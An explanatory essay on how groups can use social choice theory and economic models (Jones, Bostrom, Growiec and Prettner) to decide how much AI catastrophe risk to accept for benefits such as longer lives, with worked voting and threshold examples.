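# How groups can decide how much near-term AI risk to accept for later benefits

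## The decision and the differences a group must settle

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring large benefits, such as cures for common fatal diseases, but it could also cause a catastrophe. If safety research lowers the danger over time, a developer who releases a powerful system early takes more risk than one who releases it late. The people who would live with the outcome disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Social choice theory studies how to turn such disagreements into one decision. The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785 and took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. List (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social choice theory*, describes it as a cluster of models for combining votes, preferences, judgements or welfare into a collective result.

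### Release now, wait or never release

A group with authority over a powerful AI system can release it now, wait while safety work lowers the catastrophe probability, or decide never to release it. The catastrophe probability is the chance that releasing the system kills or permanently disempowers most people. In practice, the third option can be hard to distinguish from a very long wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone and propose a global ban of unlimited duration, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building such a system eventually.

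Waiting to release an AI system can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. If a successful release would have led to medicine that saved some of them, a year's delay means those people die. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may turn up next year, but the patient may die first. Delay would be responsible for all of the deaths only if the system could prevent every one of them immediately. Bostrom notes that medical advances from systems just short of full human-level AI would need clinical trials, and then more time to reach most of the world.

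A pause can also have side effects. It might shift work to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends, or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. Bostrom lists these possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and he grants that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

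### Four sources of disagreement

Members of a group may hold different beliefs about the probability of catastrophe. New evidence, such as the results of safety tests, can bring these beliefs closer together. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken.

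People also differ in how much they think a benefit loses by coming late. Economists usually describe this with exponential discounting, under which a benefit loses the same percentage of its worth with each year of delay. At a yearly discount rate r, one unit of benefit that arrives t years from now has a present worth of

D(t) = 1 / (1 + r)^t

This number, D(t), is the discount factor. At a rate of 1 percent, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 74 percent of its worth; at 5 percent, it keeps about 23 percent. Part of a person's rate may reflect growing wealth or the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. The rest is pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. A high rate can weigh against release, because it shrinks the distant gains that would justify taking a risk today, or in favor of it, because it makes postponing those gains worse.

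A release is a gamble, and two people with the same beliefs and the same discount rate can still differ in risk attitude. The standard way to score a gamble is expected utility: assign each outcome a number u for how good it is, multiply by the outcome's probability, and add up. If a release ends in catastrophe with probability p, then

EU(release) = p × u(catastrophe) + (1 − p) × u(success)

and a person who follows this rule prefers release when the total exceeds the utility of not releasing. The shape of u expresses the risk attitude. Suppose a coin toss will either double a person's remaining 40 years of life or end it at once. The expected number of years is 40 with or without the toss, so a person who values every year equally is indifferent. Bostrom thinks that few people would accept. If a person's utility grows with the square root of the years, the toss is worth only as much as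 20 certain years, and this person would give up 20 expected years to avoid it.

Personal exposure also differs, even among people with the same beliefs and preferences. Age and health determine a person's mortality hazard, the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, and so how long that person can wait for the benefits. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have, other things equal, a self-interested reason to prefer an earlier release. Their stated wishes may not follow that interest, since an old man may want a slower timetable for the sake of a grandchild. Some people may also want a faster one for profit or glory.

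### Agreement for different reasons

These sources of disagreement are independent, so they can cancel out and leave two people with the same verdict. Suppose Ruth, who is 85, and Tom, who is 35, must choose between releasing a system now and never releasing it. Each counts only their own expected years of life, values every year equally and does not discount future years. A catastrophe would leave both with no remaining years.

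| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a release | 5 | 50 |
| Years left after a successful release | 20 | 60 |
| Own estimate of the catastrophe probability | 70% | 10% |
| Expected years from release | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |
| Highest acceptable probability | 75% | about 17% |

The last row gives each person's risk threshold, the highest catastrophe probability at which they would still go ahead. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the years without a release to the years after a successful one.

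Ruth and Tom both vote for release. Ruth expects a disaster but has little to lose. Tom thinks a disaster is unlikely, but he has so much to lose that he would vote no if he shared Ruth's estimate of the risk. His vote also depends on his attitude to risk. If his utility grew with the square root of the years, his threshold would fall to about 9 percent, just under his estimate of the risk, and he would vote no.

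Suppose a planner averages the two probabilities, which gives 40 percent, and adds up the expected years. Release yields 0.6 × 80 = 48 years and no release yields 55, so the planner rejects release even though both members prefer it. This violates the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer an option whenever every member prefers it.

The planner may still be right. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls unanimity "spurious" when people share a preference but have different reasons for it, meaning different probabilities and utilities. He does not assume that anyone is irrational. Ruth and Tom can each defend their vote, but an outside observer cannot accept both defences at once. Mongin concludes that preferences alone do not bind the observer, who must also know the reasons for them.

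Later authors have proposed conditions for which agreements should bind. In a standard example, which List retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. No shared estimate of who will win would make the duel attractive to both. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler therefore count an agreement only if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. This condition rules out the duel, but it would bind the planner to Ruth and Tom's vote because any probability below 17 percent makes release attractive to both, even though Ruth thinks such a figure is far too low.

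*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) had proposed a stricter limit, applying the Pareto condition only to choices that involve identical beliefs. This limit leaves the planner free to refuse. The paper also proves that a group following this limit must form its utilities and probabilities as weighted sums of its members' own, which is the form the planner's calculation takes.

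Even when people hold identical beliefs, their agreement may be unreliable. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. For example, two reviewers might each find one of two faults that make a system dangerous only if they occur together. Both would report a low risk and favour release, but they would change their minds if they compared notes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) focuses on tastes instead. It examines a version of the principle that a group must respect unanimity when its members' tastes over the relevant outcomes agree. Ruth and Tom wouldn't meet that condition either, because they value the same outcomes very differently.

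### What a group can aggregate

The simplest method is to collect a yes-or-no vote from each person and follow the majority. This requires no information about people's reasons or how much they care, so it gives equal weight to Ruth, who expects to gain one year from release, and Tom, who expects to gain four. Weighting votes by what each voter stands to gain or lose would produce higher total utility, but somebody would have to compare those stakes.

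With three options, a majority vote may produce no winner, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one member prefers releasing now to waiting, and waiting to never releasing. Another ranks waiting first, never releasing second and releasing now last. A third thinks safety work achieves nothing, so this member ranks never releasing first but would rather release now than wait for no gain. Two of the three prefer releasing now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never releasing, and two prefer never releasing to releasing now.

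A group can instead ask each member for a preferred point on a line, such as a release date or a risk threshold. The paradox cannot arise if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. (The third member above breaks this condition by ranking waiting, the middle option, last.) With an odd number of members, the median member's favourite point then beats every other point in a majority vote. The group needs only each member's best point and some assurance that preferences are single-peaked, so it doesn't have to compare well-being between people.

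The median can be far from the mean. If five members name thresholds of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the mean is 15.6 percent and the median is 5 percent. If the last member instead claims 100 percent to raise the group's threshold, the mean rises to 23.6 percent but the median doesn't change. The contrast is sharper for dates, because a single answer of "never" leaves the group without a mean date, but it can still have a median. A group that has agreed on a threshold must still decide whether the actual risk is below it.

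Parameters are the inputs to a member's reasoning, such as a discount rate or a catastrophe probability. A group can choose one representative value for each, such as the mean or median, and enter it in a formula that everyone accepts. This requires measuring the inputs reliably. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a review of 41 studies in which measured discount rates ranged from −6 percent, at which later benefits count for more than present ones, to infinity. Much of this range seems to come from how the rates were measured. For probabilities, the group must also choose a pooling rule, the formula that combines several people's estimates into one.

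Voting on each premise separately can also reverse a group's decision. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for a court of three judges, but it also applies to committees. Suppose a committee of three will release a system only if the risk is below 5 percent and the benefits would justify a risk of that size. One member accepts both premises, another accepts only the one about risk, and the third accepts only the one about benefits. Each premise wins two of the three votes, but a direct vote on release would fail because only the first member accepts both. The committee therefore has to decide beforehand whether to vote on the premises or on the release itself.

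Combining utilities requires the most information. A social welfare function combines everyone's well-being into one score, in the familiar version by adding it up. Adding makes sense only if gains are comparable between people, which the planner assumed by treating a year of Ruth's life as equal to a year of Tom's. A rule that favours the worst-off person instead requires knowing which of the two is worse off.

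If a group refuses all comparisons of well-being between members and uses only their rankings of three or more options, Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can do all of the following: accept every possible set of rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, satisfy the Pareto condition, rank any two options solely by how members rank those two, and avoid making one member a dictator. Comparing members' gains or levels of well-being removes the impossibility, but these comparisons are hard to defend if well-being is a private feeling. Baum also discusses people with "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for any benefit. Someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives has, in effect, an infinitely strong objection to release, so a planner who caps the strength of that objection misrepresents the person's view.

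### Who counts as a stakeholder

Each of these methods starts from a list of members. The members may be a company's safety committee, a national electorate, a group of countries or everyone the release would affect. When countries vote, a small one may have as much say as a large one, just as each American state has two senators whatever its population. Baum calls the question of who belongs on the list "standing" and argues that a voting procedure cannot settle it on its own, because somebody must draw up the first list before the people on it can vote to extend it. For example, American women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

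Some of those with the most at stake cannot vote. About a quarter of people are under 15, and children depend on their parents to speak for them. Animals would need human proxies, who must guess what an animal wants. Baum also considers AI systems, but if they had standing, their owners could copy them until they outvoted everyone else.

Future generations need proxies too, and they could vastly outnumber the living, since the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps a few billion years. Counting them could overturn the case against waiting, because Bostrom's argument from the daily death toll counts only people who exist now. He cites his own 2003 work for the view that once possible future people count, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

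## One planner standing for everyone: Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

Economists often set disagreement aside by imagining a single planner who chooses for the whole population, with one attitude to risk and one discount rate. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this method to advanced AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024). He supposed that AI would make everyone richer but might also kill everyone, and asked how long a planner should keep using it. The answer depends heavily on the planner's attitude to risk, so a group that wants to use the model must first decide whose attitude to put into it.

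### The stopping rule

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of running AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner chooses T. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever, so T is closer to a measure of how intensively people use AI than to a number of calendar years.

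Suppose there are N people, each with a yearly utility of u(c), and the planner discounts future utility at a rate of pure time preference ρ. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Expected welfare is then

EU(T) = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

Running AI slightly longer raises each survivor's yearly utility by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of u(c) at risk with probability δ. The planner should stop when the expected loss equals the gain, δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

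δ × v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000.

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10 percent, five times the long-run rate of the United States, and the yearly risk δ at 1 percent, a figure he describes as made up. The planner should then run AI until v(c), the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to g/δ, which is 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which v(c) already exceeds, so the planner should never start. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. People who agree on the growth rate and the current value of a year of life will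 therefore agree on whether to start, even if they disagree about when to stop.

### Three risk attitudes

Jones expresses risk attitude through the curvature of the utility function, written γ. The higher the curvature, the faster extra consumption loses its appeal, and the less risk a person will take to get it. For γ above 1,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and for γ = 1 the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that v(c₀) = 6. With present consumption set to 1, the rule gives the following results. The number of years is ln(c)/g, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−δT).

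| Curvature | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when v(c) = 10 | Years of running AI | Cumulative extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40.0 | 33.0% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% |

These figures match Jones's table, which rounds the risks to 33, 4 and 2 percent. A planner with a curvature of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. A planner with a curvature of 2 stops when consumption is 57 percent higher, because by then more consumption adds little to a life that has become more valuable.

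If the three planners formed a committee, its answer would depend heavily on what it averaged. Averaging their preferred durations gives 15.6 years, while averaging their curvatures gives a curvature of 2, which implies a duration of 4.5 years.

The longer run would serve most of the committee badly. Its cumulative risk is about 14.5 percent. On a scale where each member's utility today is 6, expected utility falls to about 5.8 for the member with curvature 2 and 5.5 for the member with curvature 3, so both would rather never start. All three prefer the 4.5-year run to not starting. That run would also win a majority vote, because each member's preferences are single-peaked and 4.5 years is the median choice. (The median duration always belongs to the member with the median curvature, since a higher curvature means a shorter run. Means don't carry over in this way.)

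The committee could also add up its members' expected utilities. If the utilities are scaled so that everyone gets the same utility from present consumption and the same gain from a small increase in it, the total is highest with a run of 5.4 years, at a cumulative risk of 5.2 percent. Giving double weight to the member with curvature 1 lengthens the best run to 8 years.

Even people with the same utility function will disagree if their incomes differ. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would run AI for about 11.5 years, accepting a cumulative risk of nearly 11 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would not run AI at all. Jones draws the same general conclusion, that poorer people should be more willing to gamble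 than richer people.

### Why pure time preference drops out

The stopping rule does not depend on the discount rate, ρ, which is convenient because economists disagree widely about how to discount the future. A planner who discounts at 1 percent would run AI for the same time as one who discounts at 5 percent. The rule does not depend on population size either. Both scale the endless stream of utility that growth would improve and extinction would destroy, so changing either one changes the gain from growth and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

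This result depends on growth and danger arriving together. If the danger is immediate but consumption rises only 30 years later, the break-even risk falls from 1.7 percent a year to about 1.2 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, and to about 0.4 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the actual risk is 1 percent a year, a planner with the lower discount rate therefore starts, while one with the higher rate does not.

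Time preference also matters if waiting makes AI safer, because the planner must then compare a postponed gain with a smaller danger. Jones leaves out the option of waiting. He suggests that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculation applies from then on. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow a pause. A coding error made the original search settle on local optima, and a correction in August 2025 found that pauses are optimal for some parameter values. A planner might also pay to reduce the risk. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones estimated in later work that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk.

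### When AI also lowers mortality

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and replaces the yearly danger with a single one at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent and mortality may halve, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date and launches if

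U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

where δ now stands for the one-time extinction risk. The planner's risk threshold is therefore 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI). Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
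| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When curvature exceeds 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption raises the threshold only a little at curvatures of 2 and 3. This ceiling does not limit the benefit of longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the threshold at a curvature of 2 would still be about 26 percent, so nearly all of the planner's tolerance for risk comes from the medical benefits. These benefits also narrow the disagreement over risk, because the highest threshold is 18 times the lowest with growth alone but only about twice the lowest with halved mortality.

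The effect of the discount rate in this model depends on mortality. Jones lowers the rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. At a curvature of 2 and with infinite consumption, the threshold falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the future that extinction would end. If mortality halves, the threshold rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the planner also gives more weight to the years of life gained.

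These thresholds are high because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts every additional person. If births fell in step with deaths, the population at each date would be unchanged, and the 29 percent threshold would drop back to 4.9 percent. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births per year stays constant, so doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The 29 percent figure can also describe a person who cares only about their own survival and has a time preference of 1 percent, but not a planner who sees no gain in a larger population and is indifferent between one long life and two short ones.

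### When one person can represent many

The best-known defence of a planner who adds up utilities is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It applies to a fixed group of people choosing between gambles, where the members and the group all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. If the group is indifferent between any two gambles whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Adding the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

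If everyone in Jones's model has the same income, beliefs and risk attitude, these premises hold and the planner does what each person would have done alone. The theorem also covers the committee with three different curvatures, but it does not supply the weights, and doubling one weight changed the answer from 5.4 to 8 years. The theorem does not cover people who disagree about the probability of extinction. In the earlier example, the two voters, Ruth and Tom, both wanted a release that a planner using the average of their probabilities would refuse.

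Many economic models go further and treat the group as a single consumer. In 1953, the economist William Gorman worked out when this is possible. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that total demand depends only on total income if everyone, rich or poor, spends an extra dollar in the same way. Otherwise, moving money between people would change what the group buys.

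Safety from extinction fails this test. At a curvature of 2, a person would give up v(c) × c, or 7c² − c, for a year of life, an amount that rises much faster than consumption. Two people who each consume the average amount would give up 6 units each. If one consumes half the average and the other consumes 1.5 times the average, they would give up 1.25 and 14.25 units, a mean of 7.75. A planner who looks only at average consumption therefore undervalues safety in an unequal society.

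Jackson and Yariv ask more generally whether a group whose members differ in risk aversion or patience can have a representative of the same type as its members. They show that, for outcomes everyone shares, this requires a very restrictive kind of utility function, which excludes the standard functions with constant curvature. If a planner adds up the utilities of the three committee members, weighted as before, the planner's own curvature is 2 at today's consumption, about 1.7 when the planner stops after 5.4 years, and close to 1 once consumption has grown 55-fold. It falls because the most risk-averse members gain little from further growth, so the others increasingly determine the planner's attitude to risk. No single value of γ therefore describes the planner's combined utility.

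### Risk attitudes first or welfare first

Under expected utility, a planner can either calculate each person's expected welfare and add up the results, or add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then take the expectation. The two methods agree if the population is fixed and everyone uses the same probabilities. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) examines what happens when people give extra weight to bad outcomes, which the philosopher Lara Buchak thinks can be reasonable.

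In Buchak's theory, a person applies a risk function r to the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. If r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain. Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who share this function and have equal wealth. Someone else must choose between two 100-ticket lotteries on their behalf.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
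|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E, Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E, Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F, Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F, Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Suppose that $1 million is worth one unit of welfare and $5 million is worth two. Afryea values Gamble F at 1 and Gamble E at 0.9901, while Beom-seok values them at 0.02 and 0.0121, so both prefer F. Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two gambles produce the same total welfare and differ only in who gets it. A planner who adds up welfare first is therefore indifferent and may choose E, even though both people prefer F.

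Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to respect other people's risk attitudes should choose F. That means calculating each person's prospects with that person's own risk function, then adding up the results. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew prefers to average the risk functions, giving more weight to cautious people, and apply the average to total welfare. He replies that the planner owes people a justification for the risk function, not for the final choice. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because any reason the planner could give Afryea and Beom-seok for choosing E would support F equally well.

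Extinction makes Mogensen's method hard to apply. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no level of welfare if it goes extinct, so that person's prospects have no defined value. Mogensen concludes that respect for risk attitudes can guide decisions only about people who will exist either way. For a decision to release AI, that would include people alive today but leave out most of the future people Jones's planner counts.

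### Leaders' risk attitudes in place of society's

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) doubt that a planner with typical preferences will decide whether to deploy a transformative system. The choice will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers and public statements, they think, suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of around 10 to 25 percent while their companies continued to develop AI. If such people decide for everyone, humanity may act as though it were much less risk-averse than its average or median member.

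The paper estimates how much this could matter. It compares growth of 1.75 percent without an AI takeover to much faster growth with one, at the risk that a misaligned system kills everyone immediately. The paper considers a curvature of 1.5 realistic for society. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner then accepts an extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent. (The text gives 0.0028 percent, but the paper's table gives a probability of 0.0028.) At a curvature of 1, which the paper suggests could partly reflect the leaders' influence, the planner accepts up to 45 percent. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

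Much of the gap between 0.28 and 45 percent comes from how the paper values life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero utility at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, apparently because they measure it in dollars in the formula. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of 6. Using Jones's estimate in the same calculation changes the thresholds to about 16 percent for a curvature of 1.5 and 59 percent for a curvature of 1. Leaders with a low curvature would still accept far more risk than society wants, but the difference would be less than fourfold instead of about 160-fold.

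The leaders' behaviour is also weak evidence about their preferences. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that competition or geopolitical pressure might push leaders to take the gamble. A company head who expects a rival to build the same system is choosing between two risky futures, while the planner in the model can choose a safe one.

### Own death and human extinction

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each individual faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that accounting for this view could lower his thresholds.

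*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers one reason for the difference. People who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, but extinction kills the children too. Let m be the yearly chance of an individual's death and M the yearly chance of human extinction. With no other reason to discount, a selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay. A family of constant size that values its descendants' consumption as much as its own multiplies it by only (1 − M), because births replace the members who die.

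In this model, such a family would gain nothing if a medical breakthrough lengthened lives and births fell to match, but it would suffer the full loss from extinction. The selfish person would weigh individual mortality and extinction equally. Most people probably fall in between. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. One birth then makes up for only part of one death, so individual mortality still matters, though less than it does to a selfish person.

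In the same model, news that extinction is more likely makes people less willing to invest in the distant future, and Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes investment in preventing extinction. If the family believes that the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 percent, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 95 percent of its value. If it believes the risk is 0.5 percent, the benefit keeps about 78 percent. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will work, such as a pause in developing dangerous capabilities. These people would also expect a lower risk afterwards, so they would have less reason to discount the future that the measure protects.

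## Age groups voting on a launch date: Bostrom's 2026 timing model

Jones's planner chooses for a whole population, whereas Bostrom asks which launch date would give a single person the most expected life. The launch date is when developers put a transformative AI system to full use, and the best date for each person depends on their life expectancy. Bostrom's paper contains no vote, but each person's best date can serve as their vote. The numbers in the following examples come from applying his formulas to groups of voters he does not discuss.

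### One person's risk threshold

Before the launch, a person faces a constant mortality hazard m₀. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years, roughly the world average, means a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. A successful launch cuts the hazard to m₁. Bostrom sets m₁ at 1/1,400, on the assumption that new medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. The probability of failure starts at p₀ and falls as safety research advances, so a launch after t years fails with probability

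p(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The person discounts future years at a rate of pure time preference ρ. In the basic version, a year of life is equally good before and after the launch. The expected number of discounted years is then

E(t) = [1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)] / (m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) × [1 − p(t)] / (m₁ + ρ)

The first term covers life before the launch. The second covers life after it, and counts only if the person lives until the launch and the launch succeeds.

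The best date follows from comparing a launch now with a launch slightly later. Life after a successful launch is worth 1/(m₁ + ρ) discounted years, so a single year is worth a fraction m₁ + ρ of that prize. If the launch would succeed, each year of waiting costs a fraction m₀ − m₁ of the prize, because the person faces the higher mortality for longer. If the launch would fail, each year of waiting gives the person one more year of life. Waiting also lowers the risk itself, at a rate of r × p a year. The person should stop waiting when the expected cost equals the two gains:

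(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁) = p(m₁ + ρ) + p × r

Solving for p gives the person's risk threshold:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

The person's favourite date is the moment when the risk reaches this threshold, t* = ln(p₀/p*) / r, or today if the risk is already below it. (One intermediate line in Bostrom's appendix has the wrong sign in an exponent, but his final formula is correct.)

For someone with 40 years left who doesn't discount and expects no safety progress, the risk threshold for launching immediately is 97 percent, which is the figure Bostrom gets from his simplest model, where the only choice is between launching now and never launching. A discount rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold to 44 percent. If the risk also falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold drops to 15 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, this person would still prefer launching immediately to never launching, but would most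 like to wait.

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. Bostrom's tables include a person with 40 years left to live, a discount rate of 1.5 percent and an initial risk of 50 percent. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, this person should launch at once, because waiting barely reduces it. The best wait is 3 years if the risk falls by 1 percent a year and 10.4 years at 10 percent, but only 3.9 years at 50 percent, because the risk soon becomes small. Two people may therefore both want an early launch, one because they expect safety research to progress very slowly and the other because they expect it to progress very fast.

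A little more delay makes a person better off while the risk is above the threshold p*, but any further delay makes them worse off once the risk is below it. Because the risk only falls, it crosses the threshold once, so each person's preferences over launch dates are single-peaked.

### Three voters and six group decisions

Suppose three people with 10, 40 and 60 years left to live must agree on a launch date. They all believe that a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that this risk falls by 10 percent a year. They all discount the future at 3 percent a year.

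| Remaining life expectancy | Risk threshold | Favourite launch date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 42.2% | 1.6 years from now |
| 40 years | 15.1% | 11.3 years from now |
| 60 years | 10.5% | 14.8 years from now |

The group can combine these preferences in several ways.

| Method | Launch date | Catastrophe probability at launch | Chance that the oldest voter is still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean mortality hazard | 6.4 years | 25.5% | 53% |
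| Use the mean risk threshold | 7.5 years | 22.6% | 47% |
| Maximise the sum of discounted years | 8.2 years | 21.1% | 44% |
| Use the mean favourite date | 9.3 years | 18.9% | 40% |
| Use the mean life expectancy | 10.6 years | 16.3% | 35% |
| Use the median favourite date | 11.3 years | 15.1% | 32% |

A planner deciding on behalf of an "average person" must choose whether to average the voters' life expectancies or their annual hazards of death. The mean life expectancy of the three voters is 36.7 years. Their mean hazard is 4.7 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of only 21 years, because the oldest voter's high hazard pulls the mean up. The two averages give launch dates more than four years apart.

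The three voters' total discounted years are highest with a launch at 8.2 years. Compared with the median date of 11.3 years, this earlier launch gives the oldest voter about 1.6 more discounted years, while the middle voter loses about 0.3 and the youngest about 0.7. The middle and youngest voters would outvote the oldest, although the oldest gains more than they lose together.

The model probably understates how far apart real age groups are in their preferred launch dates. Its youngest voter has a constant mortality rate of 1/60 a year, and so a 22 percent chance of dying before their preferred launch. Bostrom puts the mortality of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, which would make that chance about 1 percent. Such people face almost the same mortality before a launch as after it, so if life after the launch were no better than before, they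 would have little reason to hurry until their own mortality began to rise.

### The median voter and honest answers

Because the three voters' preferences are single-peaked, the median date of 11.3 years beats any other date in a majority vote. The oldest and middle voters prefer it to any later date, such as 13 years, and the middle and youngest voters prefer it to any earlier date. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the general result, the median voter theorem, in 1948.

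The median also gives people no reason to lie. If the group used the mean favourite date instead, the youngest voter could claim to want a launch in 31.5 years, which would move the mean from 9.3 to 14.8 years, this voter's true favourite. If the other two responded by asking for a launch today, the youngest could still get 14.8 years by claiming 44.5. Nobody can ask for a date before today, but there is no limit on how late a date they can name, so whoever wants the latest date can always get it. Under the median rule, the youngest voter's exaggerations would change nothing. This voter could move the median only by naming a date before 11.3 years, which would make the launch even earlier.

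In 1980 the French economist Hervé Moulin identified every rule with this property that asks only for favourite points, treats voters alike and never chooses a point when everyone would prefer another. Under each rule, the group sets some fixed answers beforehand, one fewer than the number of voters, and then takes the median of these and the voters' answers. The fixed answers are often called phantom voters.

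With three voters there are two phantom votes. If one is set to today and the other to never, the result is the ordinary median. If both are set to never, the group launches at the latest of the three voters' favourite dates, 14.8 years, so any voter can delay the launch until their own favourite date. If both are set to today, it launches at the earliest, 1.6 years. If both are set to ten years, it launches in ten years unless all three voters want to go sooner or all three want to go later. By choosing where to set the phantom votes, a group can therefore be as cautious as it likes without rewarding voters who misstate their favourite dates.

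Moulin's result rules out both taking the mean of the voters' stated favourite dates and using those dates to calculate the largest sum of discounted years. A planner who wanted the largest sum would have to learn each person's mortality another way. Birth certificates would help with age, but the planner would have no document recording each person's discount rate.

The group could vote on a risk threshold instead of a date. If the risk falls as expected, the median launch date stays the same, because the same voter is in the middle either way. The mean changes from 9.3 to 7.5 years. A threshold has the advantage that the launch date adjusts automatically if safety work goes better or worse than planned.

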